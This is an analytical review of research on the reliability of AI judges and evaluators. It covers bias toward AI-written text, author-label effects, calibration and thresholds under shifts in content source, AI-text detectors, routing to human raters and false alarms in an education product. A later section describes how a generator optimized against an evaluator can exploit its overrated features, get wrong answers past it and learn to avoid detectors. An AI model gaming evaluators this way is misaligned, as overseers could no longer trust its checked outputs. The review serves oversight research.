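The study's own human check is less decisive. Annotators compared the 15 pairs with the largest score differences and preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, which is consistent with 17 and 10 out of 30 judgments. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. Because the check covered only the most extreme pairs, it also provides little evidence about the typical error.

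A better test holds the substance of a paper constant and changes only its wording. The researchers had a language model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph without altering the content. After the model had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the original 0.28-point gap between human and AI papers, so style alone could account for most of that gap. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clearer writing merits some credit in a review. But rewording a paper doesn't improve its method or results, and here it could move a paper from rejection to acceptance.

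Żatuchin's review describes a similar test in the opposite direction, in which researchers rewrote two competing answers in the same style. A judge's preference for its own answer then shrank by a third to a half. Style therefore explains a good part of the preference there too, and differences in content or correctness may explain the rest.

It is less clear which features of style matter. The AI papers were shorter and used a wider range of words, but part of the difference in word range may be due to length, because it was measured as the share of distinct words, which falls as a text gets longer. The reviewer also gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts used more negative terms, such as those about risks, bias and limitations. It gave higher scores to AI papers with more of these terms, perhaps because they framed the same subjects more positively. A few of the human papers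 that the researchers revised and resubmitted were still below the threshold after five rounds, including one that the real conference had accepted.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

In all of these experiments, the judges didn't know who had written what, and telling them can reverse the result. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's text.

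| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models had no preference for AI text, which is another sign that such a preference depends on the material. With correct labels, they chose GPT-4's version 20 points less often. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points for models and 13.7 for people.

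The effect was about as large when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" instead of "GPT-4" and the famous author Queneau, which suggests that the models weren't just responding to Queneau's reputation. It was also about as large when the label described the AI as "award-winning". In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the effect was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training data.

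This result avoids the main difficulty with the other studies, because it doesn't matter which text was better. If swapping the labels changes a verdict on the same two texts, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A difference of 34.3 points means that at least 34.3% of the models' verdicts changed with the labels, so their average error rate over the two conditions was at least half that, about 17%. For people, the same calculation gives at least 7%. The calculation assumes only that one version of each exercise matches the style better.

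A judge that overrates AI prose but marks down text labelled as AI may look fair when it sees the label, because the two errors partly cancel, and then favour AI text when the label is removed. An overseer should therefore measure a judge's errors with the same information about authorship that the judge will have in use. Removing bylines and other signs of origin eliminates the effect of the label, but not any effect of the prose.

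## Do competence estimates survive a change from human-made to AI-generated content?

An evaluator may make different mistakes on human and AI text. This is manageable if its competence estimate changes too, so that the system withholds more verdicts on the kind of text the evaluator judges less reliably. The estimate may fail to do this when its labelled data come from one source and its inputs from the other. The system might then withhold correct verdicts because the text looks unfamiliar, which wastes reviewers' time. A more serious failure is for confidence to rise on text that is fluent but wrong, because the system then accepts more wrong verdicts, and these go unnoticed unless someone checks them.

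As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to measure a judge's calibration separately on human and AI text. The audit by Afrin and Shihab can't make this comparison because language models wrote every answer in it. The closest studies measure scores or accuracy, so claims about confidence are mostly inferences.

### Judges' scores on human and AI answers

The most direct case is e-rater, an older essay scorer that its developers built and calibrated on human essays. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) reports that e-rater agreed well with human raters on human essays but tended to score AI essays higher than the raters did. According to the paper, features such as grammar and mechanics are enough for scoring human essays, but AI essays combine almost flawless language with shallow content. Grammar can't help a scorer tell good essays from bad ones when nearly all of them have good grammar.

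A more recent study, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), collected three solutions to each of 15 German law exam cases: one by a person working unaided, one by a person who could use AI tools, and one by a language model. Three experts graded each solution from 0 to 100 without knowing its origin, and six language-model judges scored it with the same rubric. The table shows how far each judge's average was above or below the experts' average.

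| Judge | 30 human solutions | 15 AI solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |

Five of the six judges rated the AI solutions more generously. With so few solutions, only Gemini's increase of 11 points is clearly larger than chance would produce. Half of the "human" solutions also had AI help, which probably reduces the contrast.

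GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average error on human or AI solutions, but its scores correlated less with the experts' on AI solutions (0.64) than on human ones (0.76). A difference that large would arise by chance about half the time. The experts agreed with one another about as well on AI solutions as on unaided human ones, so noisier expert grading doesn't seem to be the cause.

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace one of the experts. Two judges passed the test on human solutions, but none passed on AI solutions. Part of that drop comes from the smaller sample, because the test needs statistically significant results and each expert had graded only 7 to 11 AI solutions, compared with up to 21 human ones.

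### Judges trained on older generators

AI text also changes as developers release new models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this change using questions with checkable answers. They sorted nine open models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing which model wrote each answer.

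They trained three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges. One version of each model learned from correct judgments, another from pairs of correct and incorrect judgments (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and a third from both, which gave nine judges per training set. A judge got credit for a question only if it picked the correct answer whichever order the two answers were shown in, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives average accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics questions that were not in the training data.

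| Judge's training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Older models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Newer models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges do not generalize to stronger models. But the accuracy of untrained judges fell by almost the same amount on average (3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for trained judges), so the drop may show only that newer answers are harder to judge.

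The bottom row is better evidence of a mismatch. Training on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 4.1 points on average and lowered accuracy on older answers by 1.1. If the newer training data had simply been better, accuracy should have risen on both.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. Accuracy was on average 4.9 points lower on unseen questions than on fresh answers to questions from the judges' training data, and the largest drop was from 81.3% to 71.1%. An overseer who builds a calibration set by collecting new answers to old questions could therefore overestimate competence considerably. Both effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. Accuracy there fell by at most 1.8 points on newer answers and at most 4.5 points on unseen questions.

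The experiment didn't record confidence, so it can't show whether a threshold would have caught the additional errors.

### Labelled neighbours and distance from familiar text

Methods that use labelled neighbours will often miss a change of author, because texts on the same topic tend to be close together whoever wrote them. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of human answers and 85% of AI answers, and the selection set has 800 human answers and 200 AI ones. If the embedding ignores style, about four fifths of a new AI answer's neighbours are human. The expected local accuracy is then

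0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 85% = 95.4%,

which is ten points too high for the AI answer and slightly too low for a human one. With only human answers in the selection set, the estimate for an AI answer rises to 98%, which is the serious failure. With only AI answers, the estimate for a human answer falls to 85%, which is the mild one. In this example the judge is worse on AI text. If it were worse on human text, the two failures would change places.

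This is arithmetic on invented numbers. The classifier benchmarks and the main tests of judge panels didn't vary who wrote the input.

A distance check may be lenient when its reference texts are human-written and strict when they are AI-generated. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured distances within and between groups of human and AI texts on two datasets, and found that AI texts are closer to one another than human texts are. An overseer usually sets the distance limit so that the check accepts 95% of the reference texts, so the more widely spread human texts produce a looser limit than AI texts do.

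Suppose the distance limit is 1.5 for a human reference set and 0.6 for an AI-generated one, and the nearest text from the other source is typically 1.2 away. The check then accepts AI text when the reference set is human and rejects human text when the reference set is AI-generated. If judges tend to overrate AI text, the check should do the opposite. This result depends on the embedding, and it doesn't hold if the gap between the two groups is wider than the limit for human text. The paper found a relatively large gap, so some distance checks would flag AI text.

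Scores based on a reward model's outputs could easily fail to detect a change from human-made to AI-generated content. When LeVine and colleagues translated summaries out of English, the energy threshold that accepted 95% of the original pairs also accepted 71% of the translated ones. A change from human to AI writing in the same language is probably harder to detect than a change of language.

### Disagreement and the judge's own confidence

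Whether disagreement in a panel reveals the problem depends on what the overseer compares. In the German law study, the average scores of the most and least generous judges were 11 points apart on human solutions and 19 points apart on AI solutions. An overseer could have seen this wider gap from the judges' scores alone, without expert grades. However, the judges ranked the twelve AI systems in nearly the same order. A panel that only votes on which of two answers is better might therefore show little disagreement, even if all its members overrate AI text. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed in much the same way when every member rewarded unnecessary lists.

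A judge's own confidence is the competence measure most vulnerable to serious failure, but the evidence on it is indirect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language-model judges received cases with different amounts of machine-written explanation. Their average confidence when wrong rose from 3.46 with no explanation to 3.90 with the fullest one. But confidence also became a better guide to accuracy, because without explanations the judges had tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The explanations added information as well as fluent prose, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

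A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on the same multiple-choice answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and calibration was worse.

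The answers were identical, so this is an effect of framing and not of AI prose. It would matter if an overseer calibrated a judge on human answers pasted into a prompt, then had the same model check its own replies in the conversation where it wrote them. The overseer can easily avoid the problem by pasting those replies into a user's message too.

In one test on AI-generated text, a reward model's score margin predicted how often people agreed with its preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers rank AI drafts and AI revisions that the team's specialist reward model had scored. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

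The researchers didn't trust the same scores on human writing. Before rating award-winning authors, they added 180 human passages to the training data, scoring every passage by a famous author 10 and every passage by a writing student 7.5. The retrained model rated the award-winning authors well above every AI model. But the scores it learned from for human passages depended only on who wrote them, so this result can't show whether its margins are reliable for human prose.

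### A threshold calibrated on a different mix

Calibrated thresholds can fail even if the judge's error rate on each source stays the same. Suppose accepted verdicts are wrong on 2% of human-made items and 15% of AI-generated items. An overseer calibrates the threshold when 80% of accepted verdicts concern human-made items, so the selective error rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%.

Later the proportions reverse. With the same judge and the same threshold, the rate becomes

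0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%.

If the calibration set had 1,000 accepted verdicts and 46 errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate was about 5.8%. That bound was valid for the old mix, but the error rate is now more than twice as high. It exceeds 5.8% once more than 29% of accepted verdicts are on AI-generated items.

These proportions are of accepted verdicts, so they also depend on how confident the judge is on each source. The next table keeps the error rates at 2% and 15% but varies the share of each source that the threshold accepts.

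| Threshold accepts | Error rate, 80% of inputs human | Error rate, 20% of inputs human |
|---|---|---|
| equal shares of both | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| 50% of human items, 90% of AI items | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| 90% of human items, 30% of AI items | 3.0% | 9.4% |

In the second row, fluent AI text raises the judge's confidence. In the third, unfamiliar AI text lowers it, so the judge abstains more often and avoids some errors. In both rows, the error rate shifts when the mix of human-made and AI-generated content changes.

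An overseer who knows each item's source can recover the new rate without new labels by reweighting the calibration data, as CS-WCP does for known groups. Reweighting shows that the threshold no longer works but doesn't improve it.

### Separate thresholds and AI-text detectors

Setting a separate confidence threshold for each source solves the mixture problem. If at most 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong on human-made items and at most 5% are wrong on AI-generated ones, then at most 5% are wrong on any mix of the two. The threshold for AI-generated items will have to be stricter in this example, and few verdicts may pass it if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on AI text.

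The law study suggests that correcting scores separately for human and AI solutions could be worthwhile. Gemini, the most generous judge, scored AI solutions 18 points too high on average, but its error was unusually uniform, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If an overseer subtracted 18 points from each of those scores, Gemini would match the experts more closely than any of the other five judges. Subtracting 7 points, the correction that fits human solutions, would leave its scores for AI solutions 11 points too high on average. Fifteen solutions are too few to set such a correction, but they show why human and AI solutions may need different ones.

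Using separate thresholds requires knowing whether a human or an AI wrote each text. An overseer who doesn't know can use an AI-text detector to guess. Lee, Tack and Shin's detector, *ReMoDetect*, which is based on reward scores, ranked a random AI text above a random human one 98.8% of the time for stories by GPT-4, but only 74.5% of the time for news text by Gemini Pro. If the scores for human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that misclassifies both groups at the same rate would get about 5% of the stories and 32% of the news texts wrong.

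Those generators are old, and some detectors do better. Pangram got a perfect score in Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark by picking the AI text from each matched pair. That is easier than classifying a single text with a fixed threshold, so we can't infer from the score how often Pangram would err as a gate.

Even a fairly good detector can undermine the lenient threshold. Take 100 accepted verdicts on 20 human-made and 80 AI-generated items, and suppose the detector mislabels 5% of the human items and 10% of the AI ones. It will label 27 items "human", of which 8 are AI-generated. If the lenient threshold accepts those with the usual 15% error rate, the error rate in the "human" group is

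(19 × 2% + 8 × 15%) / 27 = 5.9%,

almost three times what the overseer expects. The one human item that the detector mislabels faces the stricter threshold, so the worst result is needless abstention. The overseer should therefore set the detector to miss as little AI text as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

Calibrating on the groups as the detector defines them also helps. A certificate for "texts that the detector labels human" already covers the AI texts that the detector misses, so it is valid even if the detector is mediocre. It fails, however, if the detector starts to miss more AI text or if the mix of human and AI text changes again.

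Human text that AI has edited belongs to neither the human-made nor the AI-generated group. Lee, Tack and Shin trained their detector to give such text an intermediate score, but a gate with two outcomes still has to assign it to one group. The right choice isn't obvious, since even light polishing raised an AI reviewer's scores for human papers in Li and colleagues' experiment. A third threshold for mixed text would need its own labels, which may be noisier because experts in the law study agreed least on the solutions that people had written with AI tools.

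An overseer could instead treat AI involvement as a matter of degree. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a statistical model that uses a few human labels to correct a judge's ratings, and tests which features of a response explain the gap between the judge's ratings and people's. The overseer could include the detector's score among those features. This would take fewer labels than setting several separate thresholds, but it assumes that AI involvement shifts the judge's ratings in the same way across topics.

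### Fresh labels from the current generator

With a labelled sample of current outputs, the judge's competence can be measured instead of guessed from its past performance. Even a small sample can expose a bad threshold. If 15% of accepted verdicts on a new generator's text are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 59 accepted verdicts is less than one in 10,000.

Certifying a better threshold takes more labels. Suppose a stricter threshold has a true error rate of 2%, and the overseer wants to certify that the rate is at most 5%. If people label 234 accepted verdicts, the threshold passes when at most six are wrong, which happens about 80% of the time. The judge can screen the texts first, so people have to label only those it accepts.

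Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs. At $10 per item, 234 labels would cost $2,340 with one expert each, or about $7,000 with three. The overseer can afford this once, but has to pay again for each new generator and each separate threshold.

Quickly made labels can have the same weakness as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes AI-written rulings in a Polish law exam that at first looked legally valid even to the expert jury. The language was polished, but the models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Raters with only a few minutes might approve the fluent errors that a fresh sample is supposed to reveal, and the certificate would then count the judge's approval of those errors as correct.

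Labels from a new task don't guarantee useful coverage. When Shihab and Afrin used 60 of them to tune one method, the number of transfers that missed the 90% target fell from 59 to 11 out of 336, but the method reached a single verdict on only about 8% of inputs.

Fresh data can also be used to update the judge itself. Singh and colleagues took three DPO judges trained on older answers and briefly trained them on newer ones. They conclude that this largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their accuracy figures don't support that. The update raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, and judges trained from scratch on newer answers were still 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate. They mistake the small gain from the update for the remaining advantage of full retraining.

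### When the generator is optimized against the evaluator

In all the cases so far, the source of the new text had no particular connection to the evaluator's mistakes. Optimization creates such a connection. When a developer trains a generator on an evaluator's scores, or keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, the process selects for whatever the evaluator overrates as well as for quality.

Suppose a generator always solves 80% of questions and never solves the rest. An evaluator passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. If the generator answers each question once, 72% of all its answers are correct and pass, and 1% are incorrect and pass, so about 1.4% of the passed answers are wrong.

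If the generator can now try each question up to 60 times, stopping when an answer passes, it will pass on nearly all the questions it can solve. If the evaluator's errors are independent between attempts, it will also pass on 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% of the questions it can't solve. About 19% of the passed answers are then wrong, although the evaluator's error rates on any single answer have not changed.

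Real attempts are not independent, so fewer wrong answers may get through. But training can get more of them through than retrying does, because a generator that learns which features the evaluator overrates can use them in every answer. Reward models already show signs of this. Lee, Tack and Shin found that an ordinary reward model scored GPT-4's stories above human ones 92.8% of the time, and they attribute such gaps to training that maximizes human preferences. A generator could also exploit a preference for predictable text, which Clymer and colleagues observed in their reward models.

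Optimizing a generator against the evaluator also makes competence estimates less reliable than a passive change of source does. It moves wrong answers into the region where the evaluator is confident, so a stricter threshold removes fewer of them. If the generator learns to exploit an error that all the judges share, their agreement can rise as accuracy falls. Reweighting doesn't help, because wrong answers that used to be rare at high scores are now common there, which changes the evaluator's competence at a given score. If the developer also penalizes text that a detector flags, the generator may learn to avoid detection.

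The calibration sample must come from the answers that remain after selection, with the same number of attempts as in normal use. If the generator is still being trained, even that sample goes out of date as the model changes, so the overseer needs new labels periodically during the run. Those labels should come from people or from an evaluator whose scores are not used in the training.

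## Studies with human raters and in deployed systems

Many systems pass an input to a person when the evaluator's confidence is too low. But inputs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues had their fact-checker rate each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of valid ratings that matched the most common one. Sending the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to human raters raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 1.6 points is probably a slight overestimate, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

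*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 1,886 questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers left out one dataset on which the model was almost always right, fitted the routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. Routing reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of four questions. The researchers estimated that they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

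The table compares the two studies, using the majority vote of the human raters.

| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed questions (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |

In both studies, the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. In those low-confidence cases, people were more accurate than the AI only in the fact-checking study, where their accuracy fell by 9 points and the AI's fell by 27. On the 122 low-confidence questions in the mixed study, people got 19 right that the AI got wrong, and the AI got 22 right that people got wrong.

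Xu, Dahmani and colleagues partly blame the model's confidence, which they describe as similarly distributed across correct and incorrect answers. Their own results suggest that confidence was more informative than this. They picked the low-confidence questions separately within each dataset, and the model got 37.7% of those 122 questions right, when its average accuracy on the same datasets would predict about 67%. Selecting for low confidence did find the model's errors, but not the ones people could correct, which routing needs to find. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router would have gained about nine points.

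Deception is an exception, because the model's confidence on those questions gave no indication of whether it was right. The model was right on 14 of the 17 deception questions in the low-confidence group, a slightly higher share than on deception questions in general. In one dataset, people caught attempts at social manipulation while the model caught technical threats. A second opinion could therefore be valuable on deception questions, but the overseer would need something other than the model's confidence to decide when to ask for one.

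The type of task probably explains more of the difference between the studies than the routing method does. On the questions most like fact-checking, which require a web search, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This is the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found, although here it comes from only three questions. A rater with a search engine can check a simple fact without being an expert, but has little to add on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. Both studies recruited members of the public online, so neither shows how well routing to experts would work.

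### Helping the raters

An overseer can also show raters some of the AI's work. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only one, showing the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy over that of unassisted raters. Raters with this help were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. The help did not lower accuracy on sentences the AI had misjudged, where raters were right 64.0% of the time with it and 61.5% without it.

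Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. This is a particular problem after routing, because the sentences that reach people are those the AI most often gets wrong. An interface that works well across all sentences can therefore be a poor choice for the uncertain ones.

The evidence for showing quotations is weaker than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. If none of the nine forms of help worked, the chance of at least one result that strong could be almost one in five. In a larger follow-up, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy, but the raters could include people who had practised in the earlier experiments. In a later round with experienced raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then made no significant difference, and showing the AI's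 reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. An overseer who sets a routing threshold for new raters will have to reconsider both the threshold and the interface as the raters improve.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a similar dependence on the AI when they showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Raters had mostly become better at agreeing with the model, since their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where it was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

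They also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This failed on every deception question. The model's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

### When the model outgrows its raters

Gabriel Recchia and co-authors reanalysed earlier, more optimistic experiments on human oversight and found that raters can look effective by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on everything else. This works only while the raters know things that the model doesn't.

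Suppose a rater answers the 30% of questions they feel sure about, with 95% accuracy, and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, the combined accuracy is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%,

which is 10.5 points better than the model alone. If a later model is right 97% of the time, the same rater brings the total to 96.4%, slightly below the model's own accuracy. The rater's skill hasn't changed, and in neither case did the rater detect a mistake in an answer they didn't already know.

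High accuracy from a model and human reviewers together could come almost entirely from the model, so a test of human oversight should compare the combined system with simply accepting the model's answer, and separately count how many of the model's errors people correct. The test should be repeated for each new model, because a threshold that sends 15% of inputs to people may improve one model's verdicts and worsen another's.

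### Judging research proposals

Some questions are hard for both automated judges and the experts who would normally replace them on specialized work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart.

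Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 independent judges tossed coins, the best would score around 60% nearly half the time, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any skill. Its improvement from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer is somewhat better evidence.

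It isn't clear whether the judges' confidence would have exposed the problem. Baig and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a proposal would win, but the accuracy figures reflect only which proposal the model favoured, not whether its probabilities were closer to 50% on the pairs it got wrong. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to be less accurate. The size of the change could help an overseer reject a weak judge, but it doesn't show which of a better judge's verdicts to reject.

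The best warning sign was that both proposals in a pair answered the same question. The AI had written every proposal in response to a question about a safety problem, and 18 of the 92 pairs shared a question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 23% of the 18, or about four pairs. The models apparently gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models.

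An overseer doesn't need to know the right answer to tell which pairs share a question, and could withhold the verdicts on those pairs. However, 18 pairs are too few to justify a permanent rule, and the researchers found the pattern only by analysing labelled results.

Passing these pairs to an expert would not have solved the problem either. Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time, compared with 42% at medium confidence and 46% at weak confidence. The researchers' confidence was therefore a useful estimate of their competence, at least at its highest level, but a single unsure expert would have been little better than chance as a fallback.

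Haste may explain some of this disagreement. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which produced better research.

Other studies suggest that the weakness isn't limited to AI safety. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 came closer than the other AI judges to a human panel's ranking of research proposals, but its rank correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 for individual human reviewers. The AI judges were closest to people on detail and clarity, and further away on novelty and feasibility.

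*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested three of the top reward models from RewardBench on scientists' preferences. The best scored 53% on feasibility, 55% on the probability of success and 49% on novelty, so a high rank on a general benchmark did not indicate competence on this task. But reward models trained on the scientists' own ratings were about 14 points more accurate on average than the strongest alternatives, and exceeded the 61% agreement between people. General evaluators may therefore do badly because they haven't learned experts' standards, which seem to be at least partly learnable.

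Skill at doing research also doesn't reliably predict skill at judging it. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments to address a research problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing time. It is newer than the 19 models in *TASTE*, so the results are only loosely comparable. Models in *TasteVal* also had an advantage because they could see the results of their experiments and correct a bad choice, whereas a judge of proposals gets no such feedback.

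### False alarms in a school product

Most of the outputs that evaluators check in production are fine, which creates a problem that balanced benchmarks don't show. If one response in 1,000 has a serious fault, an evaluator that catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of good responses is 99% accurate overall, yet only about 9% of its flags are correct.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 language-model evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students from kindergarten through high school. Each evaluator looks for one fault, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or text that breaks off. Human analysts review the flags and decide whether to change the product. Over six months, the evaluators produced 140,000 flags from 2.5 million checks, and a second judge disagreed with 94% of the flags. On one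 day, a supplier's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, although the product's answers had not become worse.

The team made three kinds of change:

- **Unanimous panels:** most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times, and flag a response only if every run fails it. The panel stops at the first pass, so a good response usually needs only one run.
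- **Different judge models:** the team chose one of three models for each evaluator. GPT-5.4 worked best for checks of structure and mathematics, and Sonnet 4.5 for many judgments of tone and teaching.
- **Softer rubrics:** many rubrics now require a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail an answer for containing three complimentary phrases, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

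On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%. The evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe faults that the team had written or generated.

The 49% is an average across evaluators that differed widely in precision. The evaluators for malformed and truncated text produced 30 flags, all correct. The other 19 evaluators produced 58 flags, of which only 13 were correct (22% precision). All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false alarms. Flags for malformed or truncated text therefore deserve far more trust than the average would justify, and most other flags deserve far less.

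Requiring unanimity is a crude way to estimate whether a judge is competent when it returns a "fail" verdict, and it can miss many bad responses. Suppose a single run wrongly fails a good response 10% of the time and correctly fails a bad one 90% of the time. If five runs were independent, they would unanimously fail only one good response in 100,000, but they would catch only 59% of the bad ones. In practice, runs of the same judge repeat many of the same mistakes, so the panel removes fewer false alarms than this and probably misses fewer faults. The team records split verdicts at a lower priority, but if the first run misses a fault, the panel stops and leaves no record of it.

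The synthetic tests can't show how many real faults the new system misses. The 570 severe cases are unambiguous by design, so catching all of them is little evidence that the system catches moderate or borderline faults, which are more likely to pass under the softer rubrics. Some evaluators had as few as 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

The tests also don't measure precision in production, because precision depends on how common faults are. If real faults were ten times rarer in production and false alarms were as common as in the tests, the evaluators' precision would be about 9%. The team also adjusted the evaluators on the 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so they could perform worse on new cases. The 21 evaluators exclude five others that checked whether responses followed instructions, which still raised too many flags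 to deploy.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they audited flags differently before and after the changes. They reviewed the original 4,002 flags partly with fixed rules, and all 88 later flags by hand. If the rules dismissed some real faults, the original precision was higher than 0.6%, which might also explain part of the surprising rise in correct flags. The drop from 4,002 flags to 88 is too large for this to reverse the main result. However, the tests don't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

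Checking a random sample of production flags would give the missing precision figure. Estimating how many faults were missed is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 passed responses might contain only one fault. The team could first check responses with split verdicts, where faults are probably more common, and add a smaller random sample of responses that passed on the first run.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

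*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice on auditing language-model judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends that developers run a judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use several judges instead of one.

For the comparison with experts, Google recommends measures that correct for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, gives no credit to a judge that passes everything, even if 95% of the answers are good:

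kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

This is a good defence against lenient judges, but MagicSchool's original evaluators were too strict, which shows that strict judges need checking too. Kappa summarises all of a judge's verdicts together, so an overseer would still have to calculate it separately for different kinds of input to find where the judge is weak.

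If a verdict's score changes across repeated runs, the rubric may be ambiguous or the case may be close, but a stable score can still be wrong. Google also suggests using separate judges for qualities such as accuracy and tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. This could reduce errors caused by fluent AI text, although a judge that looks only at accuracy may still score fluent mistakes as correct.

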